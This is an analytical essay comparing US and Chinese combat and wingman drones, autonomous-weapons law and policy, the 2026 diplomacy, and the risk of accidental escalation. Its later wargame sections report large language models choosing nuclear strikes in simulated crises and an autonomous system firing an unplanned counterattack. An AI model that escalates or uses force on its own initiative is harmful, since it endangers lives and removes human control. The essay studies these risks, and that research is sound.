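China is ahead in fielding combat drones, since its air force says the GJ-11 is in service. The comparison is uneven because the GJ-11 is mainly an attack drone, while the American aircraft are meant to support fighter jets. Nobody has publicly identified a unit that uses the small wingman drones from the parade, which are the closer Chinese equivalents.

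### Why America has no GJ-11 or Type B

The United States was already working on this kind of aircraft in the 2000s, when Boeing's X-45 programme produced experimental stealthy combat drones without tails. TWZ called the X-45C, a full-sized design, "very promising", but the Air Force had little interest in it. The US military later shelved its work on stealthy flying-wing combat drones, at least in public.

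So the gap results from a choice, and American industry probably could have built something like the GJ-11. Whether it could do so quickly now is less certain, because engineers retire and turning a test aircraft from the 2000s into a drone that a squadron can maintain would take much more work.

The Air Force chose cheaper drones that would stay close to piloted fighters. Such designs usually give up payload, stealth, range and especially performance, according to TWZ. In return, the Air Force can buy more of them and accept some losses.

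Some invented numbers show when that is a good bargain. Suppose $900 million buys either 30 wingmen at $30 million each or 10 large stealth drones at $90 million, about the price of an F-35 on the Air Force's earlier reckoning. The enemy shoots down 20 per cent of the wingmen on each mission but only 5 per cent of the stealthier aircraft. After n missions, the survivors number

30 × 0.8ⁿ wingmen, or 10 × 0.95ⁿ large drones.

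After five missions, about 10 wingmen and 8 large drones remain; after seven, 6 wingmen and 7 large drones do. The cheaper wingmen do better in a short war, or in a longer one if factories can replace the losses. They do worse if losses are heavy and replacements slow, so the real production rate matters a great deal.

Drones that stay near a pilot need less sophisticated software, so the Air Force can use a modest wingman drone sooner than an independent fighter drone. If the wingman performs poorly, the Air Force will have wasted less money and can change the next batch.

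The main argument against choosing wingmen is distance. A wingman is useful only where it can keep up with the fighters it supports, and American aircraft would have to cross much of the Pacific to reach a war over Taiwan, while China would be fighting close to home. TWZ argues that stealthy flying wings offer much greater range and payload and a better chance of survival, and says it knows of nothing comparable in the American wingman programme. Scattering short-range drones among small bases helps, but those bases would have to be close enough to the fighting for Chinese missiles to reach them.

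At $30 million each, the wingman could also be too expensive to lose and not stealthy enough to survive.

On balance, the cheaper wingman was a sound first purchase because it can add sensors and missiles to fighters the Air Force already has. It is a poor substitute for a drone that can fly far into defended airspace without those fighters, but the Air Force could still buy such a drone. *Up to six designs could move ahead* (Novelly, 2026) reports that nine companies are competing in the second stage of the wingman programme, and that as many as six designs may go forward after a concept phase that could end by May 2027. Rogoway thinks this stage could produce aircraft quite different in appearance and price from the first two.

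### Three judgements of the race

Aita argued that the United States was cautiously refining its drones, while China "prioritizes swift quantitative expansion over quality". China might need more time to match American technology, but large numbers of adequate drones could still give it an advantage in the air around its borders at the start of a war.

The military logic is sound, since a drone that arrives in 2032 can't help in 2028, however good it is. But the evidence that China has many of these drones is weak. Fifteen months after the parade, there was still no public sign of the mass production that Aita had inferred. China builds other kinds of drones in vast quantities, but a stealthy jet with an internal weapons bay is much harder to make.

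The claim that the United States refines its drones first also no longer fits well. The Air Force ordered both wingmen a month before it announced the first missile shot by either, and a year before it expects to choose the main software. By late 2026 the public evidence suggested almost the opposite, with China showing many designs and the United States trying to build large numbers of just two.

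TWZ described an "apparent fast-growing gap" between the two countries, but only in stealthy, high-performance combat drones that can operate without a piloted aircraft, a narrower category than the one Aita compared. That judgement has held up well, since the GJ-11 and its naval version have made progress and the United States has revealed no equivalent.

The gap is less certain for Type B. China may be testing an uncrewed stealth fighter, or it may have already abandoned the design. Either way, it has tried something that the United States has not publicly attempted, but only an aircraft still in testing would give it a military lead.

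According to Harici, The New York Times' reporters found it hard to name an overall leader, although their official sources thought the American programme lagged. These views are compatible, because officials can think a rival is advancing faster in some respects without ranking every kind of autonomous weapon. The reporters' caution is reasonable because the race also includes cheap attack drones, swarms and software. For jet-powered combat drones alone, the evidence supports a more definite judgement that China leads in large stealth aircraft and the United States in publicly tested wingmen.

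### What secrecy does to the comparison

The United States and China withhold different information about their combat drones. The United States publishes its targets, names its contractors and usually acknowledges crashes, but withholds the size of the order and many test results. Wilsbach declined to give more details of the July missile shot, citing operational security. China publishes films, slogans and sometimes a designation, but it does not publish budgets for individual drones and usually does not report failed tests.

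This makes American problems easier to see. The public record shows that a YFQ-42A crashed and why, but not whether a GJ-12 has ever crashed or even flown. The lack of reported failures is therefore no reason to think that the Chinese drones are more reliable.

The United States could also have a stealth combat drone that it keeps secret. TWZ repeatedly limits its claim that the country lacks one to unclassified programmes. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that Anduril plans to build a classified product at its Ohio factory, though nothing suggests that it is a large combat drone. The possibility is not evidence that such an aircraft exists, but the US Air Force would have good reason to keep one secret.

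A secret American flying wing would weaken China's clearest advantage. Proof that China had delivered a hundred drone wingmen to front-line brigades would change the comparison more, because it would show that the United States, which appears to be ahead, has a serious shortage of aircraft. Photographs of a few prototypes outside a factory would not prove this, but satellite photographs of airfields could, since a hundred jets need shelters, crews and regular flights.

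## What rules limit a drone's decision to fire?

No treaty deals specifically with weapons that choose their own targets. A combat drone is subject to the same law of armed conflict as a rifle or a missile, and to any policy its own government has adopted. Neither China's proposals at the United Nations nor the Pentagon's policy clearly forbids a wingman drone from firing without a person approving the shot.

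### What the law requires of any attack

The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, places three main duties on an attacker. The First Additional Protocol, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, sets them out most fully. China has joined the protocol, and the United States accepts the basic principles without having joined.

The rule of distinction allows a military to aim attacks only at combatants and military objectives, such as an enemy bomber. It normally protects airliners, and it also protects pilots parachuting from an aircraft in distress.

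Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm the attacker expects is excessive compared with the military advantage. Suppose an enemy aircraft is flying over a city, where its wreckage could kill people. Shooting it down may be lawful if it is about to bomb a crowded airbase but unlawful if it is an unarmed transport flying home.

Precaution requires the attacker to do what is feasible to check the target and reduce civilian harm, and to call off the attack if the target turns out to be the wrong one.

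Lawyers disagree about how these duties apply when software picks the target, because the law assigns them to people. The Protocol places the duty to check on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Critics of autonomous weapons argue that a machine can't make this decision in the legal sense. Proportionality has no formula, and the value of shooting down one aircraft depends on the rest of the battle, which the drone may have no data on.

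Defenders of autonomous weapons reply that the law has never required a person to approve each shot. A commander who sends out a drone can judge the risks beforehand and limit where it flies, how long it searches for targets and what it may attack. They add that human crews also make terrible mistakes, such as shooting down airliners.

The defenders are right about the law as it stands, but their argument weakens as time passes after launch. Suppose a commander checks a patrol area over the sea and finds no airliner within 150 km of its edge. An airliner flying at 900 km/h covers 15 km a minute, so the check is good for

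150 ÷ 15 = 10 minutes.

After that, either someone has to check again or the drone has to recognise an airliner by itself. If an enemy has jammed the data link, only the drone can make that check.

The other difficulty is holding individuals responsible. A state is responsible for what its weapons do, whether a person or a machine chose the target. Convicting a person of a war crime is much harder, because prosecutors generally have to prove intent or something close to it. A commander who used a tested drone within its limits may have had no reason to expect it to attack an airliner.

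### China's narrow definition

The main forum for this argument is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. One bans lasers designed to blind people. In 2016 China supported a similar binding protocol on lethal autonomous weapons.

On 13 April 2018, the Chinese delegation told a CCW meeting that it wanted to ban fully autonomous lethal weapons. Wareham (2018), in *Report on Activities*, written for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, noted that China wanted to ban only their use. Countries could therefore still develop, build and store them. Kania (2018), in *China’s Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, reported that the Chinese air force released details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms on the same day.

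In a position paper released a few days before the announcement, China listed five characteristics of a lethal autonomous weapon. A weapon counts as one only if it is lethal, acts without human control throughout its task, cannot be stopped once started, kills indiscriminately, and learns by itself in ways that exceed human expectations.

China reused the list in its *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), which divides autonomous weapons into unacceptable and acceptable ones. The paper proposed that countries work towards a legal ban on weapons with all five characteristics. Five yes-or-no conditions allow 32 combinations, and the ban would cover only one. It could be even narrower, because China described the list as "not limited to" these five and could add a sixth.

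Acceptable weapons may be highly autonomous but must always be under human control. People must be able to suspend them at any time, and they must comply with the principles of distinction, proportionality and precaution. Each country would decide how to apply these rules.

### Would the ban cover a wingman drone?

The table applies the five conditions to an armed wingman that its controller can recall. The third column shows the result if a person must approve each shot, and the last shows the result if the designers have removed this step.

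| Condition | What China requires | With approval | Without approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lethality | Enough explosive to kill | Met | Met |
| Autonomy | No human control during the whole task | Not met | Arguably met |
| No termination | No way to stop it once started | Not met | Not met |
| Indiscriminate killing | Kills whatever the conditions or target | Not met | Not met |
| Evolution | Learns beyond human expectations | Not met | Not met |

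An ordinary wingman does not meet four of the five criteria, so the ban would not cover it. Removing the approval step would change the result for only one of them, and even that is debatable, since a lawyer could argue that the person who chose the patrol area had intervened in the task.

The recall order is enough to take the drone outside the definition. Kania noted in 2018 that a failsafe for shutting down a malfunctioning weapon would have the same effect.

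Jamming makes the third condition harder to apply because operators can't stop a drone while jamming blocks the recall order. China does not specify whether "no way to terminate" refers to the weapon's design or to battlefield conditions. A designer could avoid the problem with a timer that ends the attack after, say, 20 minutes.

Even a drone that can't be stopped, because its designers left out both the timer and the recall order, would escape the ban. China describes indiscriminate killing as attacking without regard to the target, and this drone still tries to tell enemy aircraft from others. It may do this badly, but making frequent mistakes is not obviously the same as disregarding the target. Its software also probably stays fixed during a flight, even if engineers trained it by machine learning beforehand. An air force would gain little from letting a weapon rewrite its own behaviour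 in combat, and would have good reason to fear the result.

The ban would add little to existing law either, since the law of armed conflict already prohibits indiscriminate attacks.

China's acceptable category is stricter. It requires that people be able to suspend a weapon "at any time", so on a plain reading a drone that keeps choosing and attacking targets after losing contact would not qualify. But that drone would be unacceptable only if it had all five characteristics. The 2022 proposal leaves a wide gap between the two categories, and a drone that keeps fighting under jamming, which may be the weapon armed forces most want, falls into that gap.

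Kania saw China's position as strategically ambiguous, which let Beijing sound sympathetic to a ban while keeping its options open. Part of the evidence is a 2011 Chinese military dictionary that describes an AI weapon as one that automatically pursues, distinguishes and destroys enemy targets. Many weapons fit that description without meeting the diplomats' five conditions.

In 2018, Kania thought the PLA was unlikely to deploy fully autonomous weapons soon, because it favours central command and is reluctant to trust even its own officers with much independence. The technology was much cruder then, but the PLA still has the same reasons for wanting control.

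A later working paper by China (2025), dated less than three months after the Beijing parade, does not repeat the proposal for a ban. China called for a balance between "legitimate military security needs and humanitarian concerns" and described the CCW as the best forum for these discussions. The omission is only weak evidence that China's policy has changed, because the paper covers conventional weapons in general and much of it is about clearing landmines.

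### The American directive does not ban autonomous weapons

American policy does not ban autonomous weapons or require a human in the loop, though people often believe it does. Pentagon Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* also corrects the belief that the policy bans these weapons.

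"Appropriate" is deliberately flexible. American officials have said at the UN that the right level of human judgement varies with the weapon and the situation, and that it need not involve manual control. A commander might exercise judgement by deciding where, when and against what kind of target to use a weapon that then picks individual targets itself.

The directive works mainly by requiring senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon twice, once before formal development begins and again before it goes to units. The Pentagon's head of policy, its head of research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff review it for the first approval. For the second, the head of acquisition replaces the head of research.

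The officials check, among other things, that the weapon has been tested realistically, that lawyers have reviewed it, and that it will stay within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't stay within those limits, it must end the attack or get further instructions from an operator. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review, but not the legal review, when the military need is urgent.

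Some weapons don't need the senior review. A wingman that attacks only targets an operator has selected is exempt because it counts as semi-autonomous. Supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles are also exempt, so a drone might be able to shoot at an incoming missile by itself while an operator watches. A wingman that chooses which enemy fighters to attack would normally need the two approvals, which the Air Force could request.

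After the 2026 missile test, the Air Force said that a human operator must release the YFQ-44A's weapons. This rule is therefore stricter than anything the directive requires, and the Air Force, which chose it, could change it.

At the UN, the United States argued in *Characteristics of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2017) for discussing the general characteristics of such weapons instead of negotiating a definition. This approach leaves more room for new technology, but makes a ban almost impossible to write, since a ban has to define what it covers.

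The Pentagon became more impatient about AI in 2026. In January Pete Hegseth ordered every branch of the military to adopt AI and to "accelerate like hell", The New York Times reported. In March the Pentagon labelled the AI company Anthropic a security risk, partly because the company wanted to limit the use of its technology in automated weapons.

An order to adopt AI faster does not cancel the directive, which the Congressional Research Service still treated as current policy in its 2026 briefing. Congress has required the Pentagon to report any change to the directive within 30 days, but a defence secretary can rewrite it without a vote because it is an internal policy. Officials under pressure to hurry could also approve weapons more readily or grant more waivers without changing the directive. Outsiders would struggle to notice because the Pentagon does not normally publish its reviews.

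### What the two governments have promised each other

In Lima on 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House statement quoted in The Star's *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons* (2024). Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, called this an important statement about AI and nuclear doctrine. Neither country was thought to be about to give AI control of its nuclear weapons, according to The Star's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024).

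The pledge is not binding, and it does not cover a drone firing an ordinary missile at a fighter. In April 2026, The New York Times still described it as the two countries' only major agreement on AI weapons.

In September 2026 China and the US agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to speed up work on crisis communications between their militaries, ABC News reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). Such a channel helps after something has gone wrong, but it does not limit what either side's drones may do.

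If the American account is right, Donald Trump and Xi went further when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also quotes two narrower versions from the same interview: that AI must not be autonomous "for major military actions", and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

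These versions would affect a wingman very differently. If a general orders 50 drones to clear enemy fighters from an area and the drones pick their own targets, the operation satisfies the last version because a human launched it. But it breaks the first, because software made 50 or more decisions to fire without anyone's involvement. A single drone shooting down a single aircraft might not count as a "major" action, though the country that lost the aircraft would probably consider it one.

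Other accounts of the talks are vaguer. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said that the leaders had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while the Chinese account referred to keeping AI "always under human control". The Chinese phrase resembles the description of acceptable weapons in China's 2022 proposal, which allows a high degree of autonomy. The two governments could mean different things by their statements, even if both are acting in good faith.

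Voice of America reported in November 2026 that no written statement released after the talks contains the agreement Bessent described. Udinmwen (2026) wrote in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that, a week after the interview, neither side had explained how the agreement would work. A spoken principle with at least three wordings gives drone designers no clear rule to follow. The leaders may still have agreed on a general principle, and Bessent had no obvious reason to invent one.

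### The UN talks in November 2026

While Trump and Xi were meeting in Shenzhen, members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) were in Geneva for a five-day review conference. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had set 2026 as the deadline for starting negotiations on autonomous weapons. Seven countries, led in public by Brazil, proposed starting the negotiations. Around 100 countries supported the proposal, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding measures, according to The Express Tribune's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026).

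The CCW has 128 members and decides by consensus, so any member can block an agreement. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how this changed the text. Early in the week, a clear majority backed negotiating a legally binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, "consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate". On Friday the protocol became a "framework protocol", which few delegates seemed to understand, and then an instrument with binding and non-binding elements.

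At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, supporters of a treaty offered to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and by 3:30 both had been removed. The final text commits countries to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", but leaves the instrument's legal status unsettled.

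Løvold's article appeared in a publication of Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, and its tone is disappointed, but news agency reports agree on the result. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) describes two more years of discussion, with an accord possible by 2028 and no commitment to binding rules. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that people might see the glass as half empty.

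China barely appears in these accounts of who blocked what. If Russia and the United States were objecting, China had little need to, and the result fits its stated preference for consensus in this forum. None of this shows how China would have voted on a stronger text.

Supporters of a treaty could now negotiate outside the CCW, as countries did in the 1990s for anti-personnel landmines, agreeing on a full ban in 1997. That ban has prevented a great deal of harm, but the United States, China and Russia never joined it. If they also stayed out of a treaty on autonomous weapons, it would not restrict the drones most likely to fight each other over the western Pacific.

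### Why software limits are hard to verify

Even a clear treaty that every major power had joined would be hard to verify, because the step requiring human approval to fire can be removed without changing the aircraft. Traditional arms control relies on counting objects that satellites can photograph or inspectors can see in person, such as missile silos and bombers.

Inspectors could ask to read the drone's software, but few governments would agree, because the code would reveal how the drone searches, what confuses it and how to jam it. Reading the code may not be enough anyway, since nobody can find a rule about airliners or human approval by directly reading software trained by machine learning.

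Testing the drone's behaviour avoids some of this, but cannot cover every situation. Suppose the software takes account of 20 yes-or-no conditions, such as whether the link is working, whether the drone is over the sea and whether a certain wartime code is present. There are

2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations.

A simulator running nonstop would need almost two years to test all of the roughly one million combinations at one minute each. A dishonest programmer could make the drone fire without approval in only one of them, and inspectors who tested a thousand at random would have about one chance in a thousand of finding it.

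Inspectors would also need to know that the software they approved was still on the aircraft. They could record its cryptographic hash, a short string calculated from a file. If anyone alters the file, the hash almost certainly changes. Hashes are a good way to compare two copies, but the inspectors would have to trust the computer that reports the result, which belongs to the country under inspection. That country's engineers could also load different software soon after the inspectors leave.

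A physical lock would be somewhat better. The United States fits many of its nuclear weapons with devices that block detonation until someone enters a code, and a drone's missiles could have something similar. Inspectors could at least see the lock, though they would still have to check that no hidden wiring bypassed it. Commanders would dislike it because jamming the signal that carries the code would disarm the drone.

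Some other limits are much easier to verify. Two countries could agree to keep armed drones a certain distance from each other's ships and aircraft, or to announce large exercises. Each could use radar and satellites to check the other's compliance fairly well. These rules reduce the occasions on which a drone might fire, but do not establish who makes the decision.

After a shooting, investigators could compare the drone's flight records with its operator's messages to find out whether a person had approved the shooting. The new US-China incident channel would be a natural place to exchange these records, but the country under suspicion would supply them and would have had time to edit them.

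## Could such drones start or widen a war by accident?

Palmer Luckey, whose company Anduril builds the YFQ-44A wingman drone, thinks such weapons make a war between great powers less likely. In February 2026 he told The New York Times that Russia, China and the United States were all building AI arms as a deterrent and for "mutually assured destruction". The phrase dates from the Cold War, when each superpower could destroy the other even after a nuclear attack, so neither could gain by attacking first. Luckey applies the same reasoning to AI weapons, saying countries will not risk a fight if they know what each other's machines can do.

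Luckey profits from selling these drones, which is a reason to check his argument but not to dismiss it. The modest version is sensible. China is less likely to attempt an invasion of Taiwan if drones make it look likely to fail, and the Beijing parade sent a similar message to China's rivals. The nuclear comparison is much weaker. Everyone knows what a nuclear warhead does to a city, but a wingman drone's value depends on software and data links that both governments keep secret, so a rival can easily misjudge it. Losing a hundred drones would also be expensive, but it wouldn't threaten any country's existence.

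Jack Shanahan, a retired lieutenant general who helped start the Pentagon's main AI project in 2017, told the Times that each side in the race suspects the other of hiding something, which could push both into fielding "untested, unsafe and unproven systems". The American programme partly fits this warning, since the Air Force ordered its wingmen before choosing their main software. But it was still cautious enough to stop flying the YFQ-42A for a month after a crash.

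Luckey's argument works only if each side can see what the other has. Secrecy about combat drones makes the spiral Shanahan describes more likely. Even a clear lead could be dangerous. In *How AI could make wars go nuclear* (Keating, 2026), James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment, a research centre in Washington, says China would be under pressure to use nuclear weapons right away if the United States used AI so much better than China that it might quickly win a war over Taiwan.

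### How an encounter could get out of hand

Speed is the danger analysts mention most. In 2010 the Dow Jones share index lost nearly 9 per cent within minutes as trading programs reacted to one another, then recovered in less than an hour. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, used this "flash crash" to describe a possible "flash war", in which each side's weapons respond to the other's before anyone can intervene. Unlike bad trades, which an exchange can cancel afterwards, missile strikes cannot be undone.

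Burgess Laird, a defence researcher, argued in RAND's *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020) that a government facing fast autonomous weapons would fear a sudden, crippling attack and feel pressure to strike first. Laird also argued that once fighting began, leaders would have less time to exchange messages or look for a way to end it. Laird was writing about the United States and Russia, but neither argument depends on which countries are involved.

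A second danger is that one side misreads the other's actions. A drone might turn back because a commander wants to calm things down, or because it has lost contact and is following a stored instruction, and the turn would look the same to the other side. Machines can misread people too. Laird warned that software programmed to exploit every opening might treat an enemy's pause as a chance to attack when the enemy meant it as an invitation to talk.

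It may also be unclear who ordered an attack. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American aircraft without permission from Moscow and nearly triggered American strikes on the island (Lin-Greenberg 2022, *Wargame of Drones*). If a drone fires, the cause might be a general's order, a controller's mistake, a software fault or false data from an enemy. A government whose drone had malfunctioned would want to say so quickly, but a government that had attacked on purpose might also claim a malfunction.

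Finally, commanders may take more risks with aircraft that have no one on board. CNAS (2017), a Washington research centre, surveyed experts and members of the public in 2016. Almost 70 per cent were willing to send a drone into disputed territory, compared with 38 per cent for a piloted aircraft, according to AFCEA's *Drone Use Influences Choice to Start or Escalate Conflicts*. Respondents were also more willing to shoot down a rival's intruding drone (71 per cent) than a piloted aircraft (58 per cent).

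Treating these shares as probabilities, which is a crude simplification, gives the chance that one side sends an aircraft and the other shoots it down:

Drone: 0.70 × 0.71 ≈ 0.50

Piloted aircraft: 0.38 × 0.58 ≈ 0.22

On these figures, drones would produce about 2.3 times as many shootdowns. They would reduce the overall danger only if each shootdown were less than half as likely to lead to something worse. Researchers have used war games to test whether this is so.

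### RAND's game of 2020

RAND, an American research organisation that works with the military, published the best-known wargame on autonomous weapons in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues. The game set China against the United States and Japan in a future East Asian crisis. Both sides had large numbers of autonomous systems, and players could choose how much autonomy to give their weapons.

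An account by the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese research institute, describes the game's main moves. China declared that it would impose its will on the region. The United States and Japan held exercises around the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims, and set their ships' missile defences to full autonomy. China only watched. Its AI then directed a single destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The move made no sense to the American players, and the blockade failed.

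China turned to submarine attacks on shipping and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. The allies sent forces to hunt the submarines, and China shot down some of their uncrewed aircraft. Nobody had yet died. The allies then decided that China had gone too far and sank a crewed Chinese submarine. China answered with a full-scale missile attack on the allied fleets, which withdrew with damage and casualties. The American players said they would have considered attacking China's aircraft carriers if the game had continued.

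The New York Times describes another episode in the wargame, in which a system operated by the United States and Japan responded to a North Korean missile launch by firing a counterattack on its own, which the players had not expected. The RAND team concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to "inadvertent escalation". This is the clearest example of a machine acting before its operators decided to, but the Times does not report what the counterattack hit or whether anyone could have stopped it. The Japanese account omits the episode.

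Misunderstanding and low-stakes targets contributed more to the main escalation than speed did. China could attack uncrewed ships and aircraft without killing anyone, so each step seemed safe until the allies responded by killing a crew. The allies mostly kept people in charge of decisions and put machines at the front, while China left many decisions to AI and had more people in harm's way. The RAND researchers thought the allied arrangement was less likely to lead to escalation, but it let China set the pace.

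Some of the results fit poorly with Luckey's argument. The researchers found that crewed systems might deter better than uncrewed ones, presumably because a government that puts its own people at risk looks more committed. Players also used higher autonomy settings to show resolve, but around the Senkakus this had no visible effect on China.

A single war game can show that a chain of events is plausible and reveal a problem that planners had missed, but it can't show how likely that chain is. Even if war would break out in only one run in twenty, RAND's single run could have been that one. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, add that war games usually have too few runs and too many uncontrolled variables, and that they give players a strong bias towards action.

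The division of labour in the game is also out of date. China now has its own stealth drones to put at the front, and Chinese commentators expect people to direct them for a long time to come.

### When only a machine is lost

Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at MIT and former Air Force intelligence officer, designed a game that allowed a comparison. He ran it in 2017, according to Military Times' *Will the rise of drone warfare unintentionally drag the world into more conflicts?* (2019). All 28 participants had military experience, and half had worked in air defence or with drones. He randomly assigned them to seven teams and gave each team 30 minutes to plan a response after an invented country shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft over an ally's territory.

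Everything was identical for the seven teams except the aircraft. Four learned that it was an unarmed Predator drone, and the other three learned that it was a piloted MC-12 whose crew of four had died.

None of the four drone teams recommended a military strike, but all three piloted-aircraft teams did. If the type of aircraft made no difference and three of the seven teams were going to strike anyway, the chance of random assignment putting exactly those three in the piloted group was 1 in 35. That is fairly good evidence for such a small experiment. The teams' discussions also support it. An Army officer on a drone team said, "We are not going to war over a Predator," while a colonel whose scenario included the dead crew said that "the gloves are off".

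Lin-Greenberg then gave a similar scenario to 158 American officers, who chose from five responses ranging from no action to a limited airstrike. They again favoured milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when rescuers had saved the pilot, so deaths alone do not explain the difference.

Past incidents also suggest that countries retaliate less over a lost drone than over a lost piloted aircraft. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a piloted Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. The price of the drone doesn't seem to matter much. In 2019 Iran destroyed an American drone worth $130 million, and the United States responded with a cyberattack. President Trump said that a person on board would have made "a big, big difference".

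The results may not fully apply to wingman drones. The Predator in the game was a slow, unarmed reconnaissance aircraft, and one participant joked that the enemy was helping to retire old drones. A wingman may be close to a piloted fighter when a missile hits it, and the pilot has to wonder whether another missile is already coming. One of the drone teams also planned to send fighters to escort future drone flights, which would put people back within range of enemy fire.

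The experiment also tested only one side's reaction to a single loss. Lin-Greenberg expects repeated losses to provoke stronger responses, and found in another game that leaders may be more willing to shoot at drones if they expect little retaliation. In his later book, *The Remote Revolution* (2025), he argues that drones encourage governments to use force, but that operations involving them are less likely to grow into wider conflicts. MIT News' *How drones are altering contemporary warfare* makes clear that he does not claim drones prevent war.

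RAND's game and these experiments are compatible, because Lin-Greenberg studied how people respond to losing a machine, while RAND also let machines make decisions. Drones probably make escalation less likely when they are attacked but more likely when they attack.

### Newer games with AI

In autumn 2025 Keating, a journalist, played a Chinese military leader in a game about Taiwan run by Stanford University's Hoover Institution. The players could switch on an AI system, which had been 95 per cent accurate in tests, to coordinate the defences of Chinese ships. Every group required a person to give the final order to fire, and kept that rule no matter how bad the crisis became. In the game, the system still malfunctioned and killed Americans on a ship.

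The organisers scripted the malfunction, so the game provides no evidence of how often such failures happen. The players' refusal to let the system fire by itself, even though they were worried about losing ships, is more informative. But they were mostly Washington staffers and China specialists, and Chinese commanders might choose differently.

Other researchers have replaced the players with large language models. Kenneth Payne found that the models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of his simulated crises. In League and Dawson's games, by contrast, two nuclear-armed states avoided war when they set their own goals, even after one received extra weapons. But when the researchers ordered that state to settle a border dispute on its own terms, the order led to nuclear strikes. League and Dawson played each version only a few times and do not know which features of their set-up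 mattered.

These models were making decisions for whole governments, which is very different from controlling a drone, but the finding about goals could still apply to a wingman. A drone assigned to clear an area of aircraft may act more aggressively than one assigned to protect its fighter, even if both run the same software.

### A hypothetical encounter near Taiwan

Imagine that a two-seat Chinese J-20S is directing six wingman drones east of Taiwan during a crisis. All the details here are invented. One drone turns towards an American patrol plane 40 km away, and the two close at half a kilometre per second. The plane's crew release flares in case of a missile. The drone's software mistakes the flares for an attack and prepares to fire at a distance of 10 km, which it will reach in

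(40 − 10) ÷ 0.5 = 60 seconds.

The officer in the back seat is busy with the five other drones for 75 seconds, 15 seconds for each. What happens to the patrol plane depends on how China has set up control of the weapons.

| Rule for firing | Officer busy | Link jammed |
|---|---|---|
| A person must approve each shot | No shot | No shot |
| A person can stop the shot | Drone fires after 60 seconds | Drone fires, unless losing the link cancels its permission |
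| A person approved attacks in the area before take-off | Drone fires | Drone fires |

The officer is 15 seconds too late to stop the shot under the second rule, but the same delay is harmless under the first because the drone has to wait for permission. A tired or overloaded controller is therefore much less dangerous when the drone needs permission to fire than when it fires unless someone stops it.

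If the drone fires and the crew die, the American government faces the situation in which all three of Lin-Greenberg's teams chose to strike. It must also decide how to respond before it knows whether anyone ordered the attack. If an American escort fighter shoots down the drone first, China loses a machine and can more easily settle for a protest. But Lin-Greenberg tested only Americans, so Chinese restraint is an assumption.

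The American crew can't tell which rule applies. If they believe a person must approve each shot, they can hold their course and call on the radio. If they fear the drone will fire by itself, the escort has a strong reason to shoot within the first minute, and shooting is easier to justify because the drone has no pilot. Even the safest rule gives China's drone little protection unless the Americans believe China is following the rule.

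A Chinese pilot with an American drone approaching would face a similar problem. The US Air Force says that a human operator must release its drone wingman's weapons, but the pilot would have to decide whether to trust that statement in wartime.

Agreeing in advance on how drones behave would help prevent such accidents. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modelled on the Cold War agreement that reduced dangerous encounters between American and Soviet ships. Governments would use it to share information about military systems that rely on machine learning. For example, they could tell each other what a drone does when it loses contact with its operators, so that a pilot who sees one turn for home doesn't mistake the turn for the start of an attack.
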